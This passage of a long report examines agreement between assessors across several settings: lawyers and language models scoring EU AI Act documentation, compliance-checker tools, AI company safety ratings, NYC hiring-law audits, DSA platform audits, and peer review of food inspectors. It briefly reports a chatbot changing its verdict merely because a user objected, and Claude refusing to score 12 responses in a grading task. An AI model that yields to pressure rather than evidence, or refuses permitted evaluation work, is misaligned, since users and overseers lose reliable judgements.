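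The assessors could mark a case as difficult but seldom did. Like the food officers who inspected the sandwich kitchen, they do not seem to have known which cases they would disagree on.

### Three lawyers and 324 comparisons

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared more experienced assessors. The paper tests software, also called PASTA, that checks a description of an AI system against several laws at once. The researchers hired three lawyers with six to ten years' practice who had all assessed AI documentation before.

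The lawyers read 18 sections from three model cards, which are short standard descriptions of an AI system's purpose, data, human oversight and similar matters. They compared each section with 18 articles, ten from the EU AI Act and eight from California's consumer privacy law, which made 324 pairs. For each pair, they scored from 0 to 5 how relevant the section was to the article and how seriously it violated the article. The work took each lawyer nearly nine hours on average.

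The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.594 for violations and 0.639 for relevance. Yang and colleagues call this moderate to strong agreement, but their description of the analysis does not specify whether the figures apply to one lawyer's scores or to the average of all three. The difference is large, because averaging cancels out some of each lawyer's errors. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, converts one kind of figure into the other:

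| | If the published figure is for one lawyer | If it is for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Violations: one lawyer | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Violations: average of three | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Relevance: one lawyer | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Relevance: average of three | 0.84 | 0.64 |

A company normally gets one auditor's judgement, so it needs the figure for one lawyer. On the less favourable reading, only a third of the variation in one lawyer's violation scores came from real differences between the pairs.

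The same ambiguity affects the study's result for the software. When the researchers added PASTA as a fourth assessor, the ICC for violations rose from 0.594 to 0.625, and they concluded that the tool made the panel more consistent. That is right if the figures are for a single assessor. But if they are for the average of the panel's ratings, they should rise whenever another competent assessor joins. In that case, a fourth lawyer as consistent as the first three would have raised the ICC to about 0.66, so the smaller rise with PASTA would mean that it agreed with the lawyers less than they agreed with each other.

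PASTA's violation scores were within one point of the lawyers' median in 94% of pairs. But most pairs involved little or no violation, so a tool that always answered 0 would also have come close on those. PASTA tended to score serious violations lower than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but it is the wrong kind of caution for safety, because underrating a serious violation can lead to a false pass.

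### What the documents leave out

Like the hospital vignettes, these documents tested how assessors judge evidence but not how they search for it, because the assessors could not ask for more records, interview a developer or visit the company.

Marino and colleagues interviewed six compliance experts, separate from the assessors, about how real assessments work. Some said that one technical document can serve as the main evidence, but that assessors also question the company repeatedly and use other material. Those conversations could make two auditors' verdicts more similar by clearing up an ambiguous sentence, or less similar if only one auditor asked about it.

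The invented excerpts were mostly believable, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5 and fewer than one in ten scores at 1 or 2. Scores for the same document could still differ sharply, and the road-hazard document received 3, 2 and 5. A language model told to include one subtle breach may also produce tidier documents than a real company, whose records can be incomplete in many ways at once.

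The assessors' legal training prepared them to interpret the Act, but practising auditors also learn how to weigh evidence and how their employer distinguishes major from minor faults. Auditors from the same firm might therefore agree more than these lawyers did. When the lawyers scored the excerpts, no court had interpreted the Act, and the technical standards that will specify its requirements were unfinished. Marino and colleagues therefore treat their results as a snapshot from September 2025, and agreement may improve as rulings and standards settle some of the disputes.

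### Language models and the median expert

Software could make assessments much cheaper. At $50 an hour, each lawyer in the PASTA study cost about $435, while the software checked a whole model card against five laws in under two minutes for about $3. If the software were reliable, a company could also avoid differences between human assessors by using it to assess every system it owns.

Marino and colleagues gave the 120 excerpts to ten language models, with almost the same instructions as the lawyers. The lawyers could look things up, but the models had only the excerpt, a description of the system and the text of the article. The researchers compared each model's score with the median, the middle one of the three lawyers' scores. These are the results for six of the models:

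| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as median | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Models, like inspectors, differ in how strict they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than one point from the median lawyer on only seven excerpts. At the other extreme, o3 mini was more lenient than the median lawyer on over half the excerpts and stricter on almost none. The full o3 model, from the same company, was more often too strict than too lenient.

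Changing the instructions can make a model stricter. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair", its scores fell from an average of 0.46 points above the median to 0.13 points above. But its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, meaning it became worse at telling good documents from bad ones.

Gemini's 0.863 and the lawyers' alpha of 0.651 do not show that the software was more reliable than the experts, because they measure different things. Alpha measures how closely individual lawyers agreed with each other, whereas Gemini was compared with the lawyers' median score, which removes much of the variation between them. For the system that scored 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5. A model that answered 5 would match it perfectly, even though one of the three experts thought the system almost certainly broke the law.

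Both people and software look better when researchers compare them with a panel than with a single expert. Suppose the scores of any two experts have a correlation of 0.65 and their errors are independent. A fourth expert, as good as the other three, would have a correlation of 0.65 with any one of them but about 0.74 with their average. An assessor with no random error would reach 0.81 with a single expert and 0.92 with the average. The median behaves much like the average here. The statistics differ too, because the kappas in the table use quadratic weights.

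A fairer test is to remove one lawyer at a time and compare whether the model's scores or that lawyer's are closer to the other two lawyers' scores. Marino and colleagues ran this test on 60 excerpts with three lawyers. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have replaced any of the three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each have replaced two, and the other seven models could not have replaced any. This is good evidence that the best models could score documents about as well as one member of this panel. It doesn't show that the models' scores were right, because the only standard was the lawyers' scores.

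Replacing one model with another could still change the results. Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.45, for o3 and o3 mini, to 0.92, for GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini. GPT-4o and o3 mini agreed more closely with each other (0.87) than either did with the lawyers. Both were lenient, so a company that used one to check the other might have mistaken a shared error for confirmation.

### Newer models

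The ten models date from 2025 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated the test with the best models of late 2026, though researchers have tested some newer models on related tasks.

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, asked eight systems 110 questions about the EU AI Act. GPT-5.5 with web search met all the criteria for a correct answer on 89% of the questions, and the best of five specialist products did so on 90%. Three of the five specialist products scored lower overall than GPT-5.5.

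The questions asked what the law requires, so a good score doesn't show that a model can judge a company's evidence. Some answers were marked wrong because they were less firm than the question's author wanted. One question asked whether software that only organises information for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The marking criteria required a clear no, and nearly all the answers failed, often because they began with "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect the author's preference. Two auditors could easily disagree about how certain a finding should sound.

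They also tested whether pressure made the systems less accurate. In a harder version of the test, each question followed a long conversation, and a simulated user objected that the system's first answer might contain invented information. GPT-5.5 with web search then answered 85% of the questions fully correctly, down from 89%. When it was given retrieved passages of the Act instead of web search, its score barely changed. An older system improved from 71% to 77%, perhaps because the objection prompted it to correct poor first answers.

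Other researchers use newer models to grade the behaviour of AI systems. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with two human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Claude refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, a kind of disagreement that human panels seldom face.

National AI safety institutes have also tested models together since 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to work out how to run such tests across borders. In a later exercise, members split the work by subject, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Such cooperation can produce a common method,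 but it is not the same as two institutes judging the same model separately. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* warns that human and automated evaluations may be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context. Such inconsistency would probably be worse in a governance audit, where much of the evidence is people's accounts of what they do.

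### Twelve compliance checkers

Companies can use free online tools to find out what the EU AI Act requires of them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or documentation. One of the questionnaires had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

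A questionnaire always gives the same result for the same answers, but two questionnaires can word the same legal test differently. The Act's ban on real-time biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a live video, covers its use for law enforcement in public places. The question in TRAIL ML's tool includes these conditions. The question in the TÜV Risk Navigator mentions only "real-time biometric identification", and the tool classifies any system that does it as prohibited. A private company could therefore answer both questionnaires truthfully and be told by one that its system was illegal and by the other that the ban did not apply.

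Two people can also answer the same question differently. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) designed a questionnaire for classifying AI systems and had 78 employees of a large industrial company use it. The questions about prohibited practices concerned a system's intended use, but several employees considered how someone might misuse the system and often misclassified it as a result. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently. Most participants classified systems from their own work, so the study can't show how often two of them would have agreed. But it shows that a fixed set of questions leaves room for disagreement. Tao and colleagues found no tool among the 12 that checked whether a user's answers made sense.

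The chatbots were less predictable. Tao and colleagues gave one, a customised version of ChatGPT, the same prompt with two underlying models. It wrongly classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk with GPT-5. An auditor who used such a tool might therefore get a different result after a software update, even if the company had changed nothing.

In another conversation, a chatbot first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but an auditor should change a finding because of new evidence, not because someone objects, since a company may also object to a correct finding. These single examples show that such reversals happen, but not how often. The small average changes that Virgolin and colleagues measured suggest that better systems are fairly stable, at least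 on questions of law.

Most of the tools barely address governance. Ten of the 12 cover the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which include the five articles that the lawyers assessed. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers any of these seven articles. Tao and colleagues suggest that the tools stop where compliance starts to depend on evidence about data, logs and an organisation's processes, which a few questions can't provide.

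Even the classifications were often vague. The researchers collected 48 reports by applying each of the eight questionnaires to six invented cases, including software for screening CVs. On average, about 65% of a report's sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some uncertainty is unavoidable when the tool lacks facts, but the reports often didn't identify which fact was missing. If the logistics company used one of these questionnaires, it would probably learn that its CV software is high-risk, but it probably wouldn't be asked when its committee approved each change.

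## Published verdicts on AI companies and systems compared

Several organisations publish ratings of AI companies, and some governments now require companies to have their AI systems or online platforms audited. The resulting verdicts are about real organisations, unlike the lawyers' scores for invented documents. But the bodies that issue them seldom ask the same question, so when two verdicts differ, it isn't obvious that either is wrong. Finance researchers have faced this problem with ESG ratings, which score companies for investors on environmental, social and governance matters.

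### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. They split the agencies' disagreements into three parts. Scope is the range of subjects an agency assesses. One agency may include lobbying, for example, while another leaves it out. Measurement is how an agency scores a subject. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight is how much each subject counts towards the final rating.

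Suppose two agencies rate the governance of the logistics company. Each score shows how far the company is above or below the average company.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | +40 (weight 50%) | +20 (weight 40%) |
| Data control | +20 (weight 50%) | +20 (weight 40%) |
| Human oversight | Not assessed | −40 (weight 20%) |
| **Rating** | **+30** | **+8** |

The ratings are 22 points apart. Scope accounts for 8 points, because only agency B assessed human oversight, and the poor score there lowered the company's rating by 20% of 40 points. Measurement accounts for 9 points, which is the 20-point difference on accountability when both agencies' scores are given the average weight of 45%. The remaining 5 points come from the difference in weights.

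Berg and colleagues did something similar for every company and every pair of agencies. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and used regression to estimate how each agency combined them. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55. Credit ratings, by comparison, have a correlation of about 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and they work from well-established financial reports.

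Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. These shares depend partly on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight was minor in both, so getting the agencies to agree on weights would have done little to reduce the disagreement.

Agreement was lowest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 on social matters and 0.53 on the environment. This is discouraging for governance audits, although corporate governance covers matters such as directors' pay that an AI audit would probably ignore.

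### Facts and questions

When agencies differ on scope or weight, they disagree about what to ask. Differences in measurement are harder to classify. If agency A read the risk committee's charter and agency B checked the dates of its approvals, they could score accountability differently while agreeing on the contents of both documents, because they would have answered different questions under the same heading.

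Some of the disagreement does seem to concern facts. The agencies' scores had a correlation of 0.92 on whether a company belongs to the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative, but only 0.59 on whether different people serve as chair and chief executive, though both facts should be equally easy to look up. The agencies may have checked at different times or recorded unusual arrangements differently.

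Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that each analyst covers a whole company rather than one subject, and forms a general opinion of it. Another is that some agencies give a company a low score whenever it leaves a question unanswered, whatever it does in practice.

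Investors pay for ESG ratings, so companies can't have caused these disagreements by choosing lenient raters. Removing a company's influence over who judges it, as the Gujarat experiment did, would therefore not be enough to make such ratings agree.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) later argued that ESG ratings still contain useful information, particularly about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

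### Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Ratings of AI companies disagree in similar ways. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rated the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. A safety framework is a published policy on how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its systems. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, such as whether it defines the greatest risk the company will accept. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

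Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues compare these scores with AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies in six areas, also puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
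| SaferAI, safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | C | C− |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They judged only what the frameworks commit each company to do, while the other two ratings also consider things like safety research and published reports on models. Meta's framework described its risk scenarios and its plans for monitoring released models in more detail. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI gives less credit for "may" than for "will".

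SaferAI had judged a wider range of documents in its first ratings in 2024. It switched to frameworks partly because companies differ in how much they publish, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to make its models misbehave. If its framework doesn't mention these attempts, an outsider can't tell whether the company still makes them.

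SaferAI rates only what companies commit to in writing, which is like assessing the logistics company from its committee's charter alone. A company that is careful in practice therefore gets a low score if it commits to little in writing, and a company can get a high score even if it breaks its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They acknowledge that only an independent audit could distinguish careful companies from those that break their commitments.

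Other ratings measure disclosure. Stanford researchers published editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and May 2024 that compared how open developers are about their models. A developer with weak safeguards could still rank high by describing them in full.

### How much does scope explain?

The AI Safety Index allows a partial check, because one of its six areas covers only safety frameworks and uses SaferAI's indicators. Google DeepMind still comes out ahead in that area, with a C to the other company's C−, but by less than the 0.69 points between their overall scores. The Future of Life Institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so the two framework scores are less than 0.6 points apart and could be almost equal.

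Different weights could explain the remaining difference. SaferAI divides its criteria into four equally weighted groups. Meta leads in three of them, and Google DeepMind leads 27% to 20% in the fourth, which covers measures to reduce risk. Doubling that group's weight would put Google DeepMind ahead by 21.8% to 21.0%. The institute lets its reviewers choose their own weights, so a reviewer who cared most about these measures could reverse SaferAI's ranking of the two companies while accepting all of its scores.

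The evidence also changed between the two ratings. The institute's reviewers used information up to June 2026. SaferAI's earlier assessment doesn't cover, for example, the framework Anthropic released in February 2026.

Meta's lead was also tiny. Raising the score on a criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to the overall result. Two or three such changes would have erased the lead, so the reversal is weak evidence of a real disagreement about these two frameworks.

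AI Lab Watch's 15-point gap is harder to explain by weighting. Google DeepMind would lead by only seven points on SaferAI's scores even if all the weight went to the group in which it does best. A difference in scope is the more likely reason for the gap, although a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other.

SaferAI and the institute both rated the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two ratings put nine of the ten possible pairs of these companies in the same order, and the exception is Meta and Google DeepMind. Some of this agreement may come from reading the same extracts, because the institute's reviewers had access to evidence that SaferAI had collected.

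SaferAI and the institute agree on the order of the companies, but their results sound very different. Anthropic's framework received 34% from SaferAI and a B− from the institute. SaferAI compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and calls its criteria aspirational. If a regulator set the pass mark at 50% on SaferAI's scale, all 12 companies would fail, while three of these five would pass if it required a C from the institute.

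### One first scorer for each criterion

SaferAI produced 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. One researcher initially assessed three of the four groups of criteria, and a second assessed the fourth, risk governance. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. The team revised them until few disagreements remained.

The study doesn't report any two people scoring the same framework independently. The two reviewers started from a colleague's score and explanation, so their agreement is more like the consensus of an inspection team. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree, for instance about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%).

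The same researcher first scored every company on a given criterion, so general strictness would not favour one company over another, but it could affect comparisons between groups of criteria. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, the total was 75% for risk governance and 39% for risk analysis. They suggest this is because AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods of risk analysis are still developing. That may be right, but a different person scored governance and may have been more generous.

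SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it rated, and discloses this. G42 came third, with 24%. It may have earned that score by following good advice, but having people who don't know of the connection score it too would be a useful check.

Such a check would be fairly easy because SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score. Another team could score the same frameworks without seeing SaferAI's results and then calculate kappa or alpha for each criterion.

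### Seven reviewers and one average

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index had seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff at the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, and each reviewer gave the companies letter grades only in the areas that matched their expertise. The institute averaged these grades to get each company's score in each of six areas, then averaged the six scores to get the company's overall score.

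The institute collects separate grades from several reviewers but keeps them confidential and publishes only averages. A reader can't tell whether a company's C means that every reviewer chose C or that half chose B and half chose D. SaferAI publishes its reasoning but reports only one agreed score for each criterion. Neither organization reports enough to calculate how well its assessors agreed.

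The reviewers disagreed on some points, according to the institute's summary of their comments. On governance and accountability, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies, and so gave them some credit for the same lack of evidence. An auditor also has to decide whether to give a company credit for having no record of incidents, which may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody wrote it down.

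Small differences between the overall scores mean little without the spread of the reviewers' grades. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If four reviewers graded an area and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade there from a D to a D+, its overall score would rise by about 0.01, enough to close the gap. The institute also converted OpenAI's 2.28 to two different letter grades, a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

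Missing answers may also matter, as they did for ESG ratings. xAI failed to complete the institute's survey of companies for the first time since the index's first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The survey may have had little to do with the fall, because the reviewers criticised xAI for many other things, including its chatbot's production of sexual images of minors.

### Thirty-two companies in New York

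Rating organisations can choose their own questions, but two government bodies applying the same law should in principle ask the same ones. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, is a rare example. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed bias audits that companies had published. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, then checked the department's work and published a report in December 2025.

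According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one issue of non-compliance in 32 audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same set.

One company can have several issues, so these figures do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Agreement between the two reviews also can't be calculated without knowing how the issues were distributed. If 17 companies had one issue each, including the company the department had flagged, the reviews would have agreed on 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa would be about 0.06. Agreement would have been higher if a few companies had most of the issues.

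The two published summaries describe the 32 differently. DLA Piper counts 32 audits, while Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, count 32 companies. The difference could matter because one company may publish several audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports under the law that contained 116 audits in total.

The issues the Comptroller found concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Some are questions of fact, such as whether the results appear on a company's website. Others need judgement, such as whether an auditor who has done other work for the company is independent. Neither summary divides the 17 issues between these types, so we can't tell how many came from missed facts.

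The department does not seem to have looked very hard. It had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office. If that is the explanation, the two bodies disagreed largely because they searched differently.

The two bodies may also have set different thresholds. A department that might have to defend a penalty has reason to record only clear violations, while the Comptroller was looking for anything the department might have missed. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the recommendations but would not commit to investigating all the potential violations, so nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations. The Comptroller's staff also knew whose work they were checking, as do the federal inspectors who re-inspect American nursing homes.

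The department took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. The sample was therefore not random, and it left out companies that should have published an audit but did not.

### Different auditors for the same duties

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act provide more verdicts to compare. The Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they meet duties such as explaining their recommender systems, the software that decides which posts people see. Articles 34 and 35 also require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

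*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the three audit opinions the law provides for: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". In practice, auditors have also used a fourth option, declining to give a conclusion.

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) reports that EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose FTI Consulting.

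Because the auditors looked at different platforms, differences in their opinions may reflect the platforms rather than the auditors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), for example, compares EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's report on TikTok for the same duties and months.

FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and advertising contributed to risk. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but didn't give it to FTI. Holznagel thinks FTI was more ambitious than the other auditors but adds that X may also have been less compliant than other platforms.

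One difference seems to be about evidence. Article 34(3) requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, calls this duty relatively easy to audit, and the other auditors gave consistently positive opinions on it. FTI gave no conclusion because it could not verify that X had kept the documents or had even created them. Even on this duty, we can't tell whether FTI demanded more proof than the other auditors or X had worse records than the other platforms.

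### Who decides what "timely" means?

Other differences concern what the law requires. The law uses words such as "timely" and "frequently", and an auditor has to know what they mean before deciding whether a platform complies. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For Facebook, EY used the text of the law and, where available, Meta's own definitions as its criteria.

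Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the content in the user's region for 24 hours. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. An auditor who accepts Meta's definitions only has to check whether Meta follows them. Another might decide that a threshold of seven is too high and give a negative opinion on the same records.

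FTI applied some tests of its own, such as readability tests to check whether X's terms and conditions were clear and intelligible, as the law requires. If FTI and EY had audited the same platform, they might have reached different verdicts even if they agreed on the facts.

Facebook and Instagram must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling their users. Campaign groups objected that the platforms' setting did not stay on. EY did not raise this as a problem, and Holznagel suspects this is because EY had never decided whether the law requires an effective choice. Two auditors who interpret the law differently on this point could observe the same setting and reach opposite verdicts.

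Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing systemic risks, but seldom judged whether the assessment was right. Whether a process exists is easier to answer consistently, and Albert's summary of the first round shows mostly positive opinions, with or without comments. But Albert and Holznagel both object that this approach leaves platforms largely free to set their own standards. If every auditor adopted each client's definitions, auditors would agree more often, but platforms would follow different rules.

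Holznagel accepts that auditors would disagree more if they interpreted the law for themselves, but considers this an advantage because several independent readings could help people reach a consensus on what the law means. This makes sense while a law is new and regulators are still working out how to apply it, but it is less helpful for a company that needs to know whether it will pass its audit this year.

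An official at the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, took a more favourable view. The official told Bertuzzi (2024) that the auditors had worked "diligently", that the first round was largely a success, and that a "loose" industry standard was emerging.

### X hires another auditor

For the second round, in 2025, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. This is the closest the audits come to comparing two auditors on one platform, but the firms did not really contradict each other. FTI had given negative opinions on systemic risk, and BDO gave no conclusion on duties for which the Commission was investigating X.

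BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold a conclusion on a duty in many cases where the Commission is investigating it, because the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. EY and KPMG had already withheld conclusions on systemic risk for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress in the first round. FTI, which did not follow the guidance, gave its conclusions on X despite an open investigation.

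The disagreement was therefore about whether an auditor should give an opinion at all. Albert argues that X could predict BDO would withhold its opinion, and regards the change of auditor as a way to escape FTI's findings. X had refused to act on FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. Changing auditors isn't improper in itself, and some EU rules for other kinds of audit require it. But a platform can avoid an unfavourable verdict by choosing a firm whose policy is to withhold judgment, even if that firm is honest.

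The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, so the decision did not settle whether FTI had been right about systemic risk.

### From many opinions to one

Auditors also use different rules to turn their opinions on individual duties into an overall verdict, even when they have similar gaps in their evidence. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), X's auditor gave no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round, but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

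Overall verdicts can also hide most of an improvement. In KPMG's figures, the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds. The share of negative overall opinions fell only from 84% to 83%, because there were so many duties that most platforms still failed at least one. KPMG is one of the auditors, and the two rounds don't cover exactly the same platforms, since four were new in the second.

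The way an auditor divides up the law can also change the count. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative opinions in the first round and had the highest share of them in the second. It kept the same auditor, as did every other platform from the first round except X and AliExpress. Wikipedia's second report had one opinion for each article of the law, while most reports had a separate opinion for each duty within an article. To compare them, KPMG counted Wikipedia's opinion on an article once for every duty in it, so one negative opinion could count several times. This may have exaggerated the increase, but Wikipedia must still have received at least one negative opinion in the second round.

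Auditors may have fewer definitions to argue about in the third round, which covers 2025 and 2026. The Act requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what this means. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that, under the guidelines, asking users their age and believing the answer is no longer enough. An auditor could previously have accepted this as proportionate. The guidelines give auditors a common reason to reject it, but they are not binding, so a platform can still argue that its own method is good enough.

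## Trials of training, guidance and peer review

Regulators who publish guidelines and certification bodies that run training courses expect clearer instructions to make auditors agree more often, but few people have tested this. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed research on how public agencies try to make their officials' decisions more consistent. They found virtually no systematic evidence on the training officials receive before starting work. Courses for people already in the job have been studied more, mostly in medicine, where they improve doctors' performance slightly. Longer, interactive courses for small groups of doctors from one discipline worked best.

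They found only one randomised trial of peer review (colleagues checking one another's work) in a government agency. The trial took place in King County, Washington, where the health department oversees about 11,000 food businesses.

### Sixteen weeks in King County

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports that researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to peer review and left the other half to work as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer review group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen partner. *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017) reports that the partners visited full-service restaurants outside both their districts and took turns leading the inspection. Each filled in a separate form, then they compared the forms and discussed the differences. The department used the disputed items to choose topics for weekly group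 sessions and to write guidance.

The partners inspected the same kitchen at the same time, but in 60% of inspections they cited major violations differently. In one restaurant, two inspectors saw Caesar salad dressing made with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one*, the department's own account, adds that inspectors generally agreed about the risks in a kitchen but disagreed about what to record on the form.

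The 60% is a share of whole inspections, so agreement on single items must have been much higher. If there were 25 items and disagreements were independent, 96% agreement on each item would be enough to produce that figure.

The researchers then analysed more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations. It also appeared to make inspectors more alike, because the increase came from those who had been reluctant to cite violations, as Ho explains in an essay with Elias, who managed the county's food programme.

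Inspectors can become more consistent while the average number of violations they record rises. In a hypothetical example, half the inspectors record four violations per visit and half record eight, so the average is six. If the lenient half starts recording six, the average rises by 17% to seven, and the gap shrinks from four violations to two. In Jin and Lee's simulation for Florida, by contrast, making every inspector as strict as the average one reduced the number of critical violations reported. Greater consistency can therefore come with more findings or fewer, depending on which inspectors change how strict they are.

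Inspectors may have cited more violations because they learned what should count as one, or because they learned where to look. Three colleagues said they had learned from one experienced inspector, who always asked deli managers to take the meat slicer apart because it can look spotless and still be dirty inside. Public Health Insider instead attributes the increase mainly to inspectors marking violations more consistently on the form. The total number of violations can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for AI audits. An auditor who learns to ask for the release log will find late approvals that no discussion of the criteria would have revealed.

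### What it cost and what it left unsolved

During the trial, the peer review group spent a fifth of its working days on joint inspections, in which two people visited each restaurant instead of one. The department therefore lost roughly a tenth of that group's inspecting capacity for four months, in addition to the time spent on the weekly sessions.

The routine programme that followed was lighter and included all the food inspectors. Elias puts each inspector's professional development at 189 hours a year with peer review, up from 145. That is 9% of working time instead of 7%. The staff who took part mostly liked learning from one another, although managers had worried that mutual criticism would cause friction and one inspector described an earlier attempt at standardisation as "torture".

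The trial tested the joint visits, group sessions and written guidance as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. All 28,000 inspections also came from one county's staff. That is plenty for measuring the average number of violations, but a precise comparison of how much inspectors differ requires many inspectors. This may be why Ho says only that variability "appeared" to fall.

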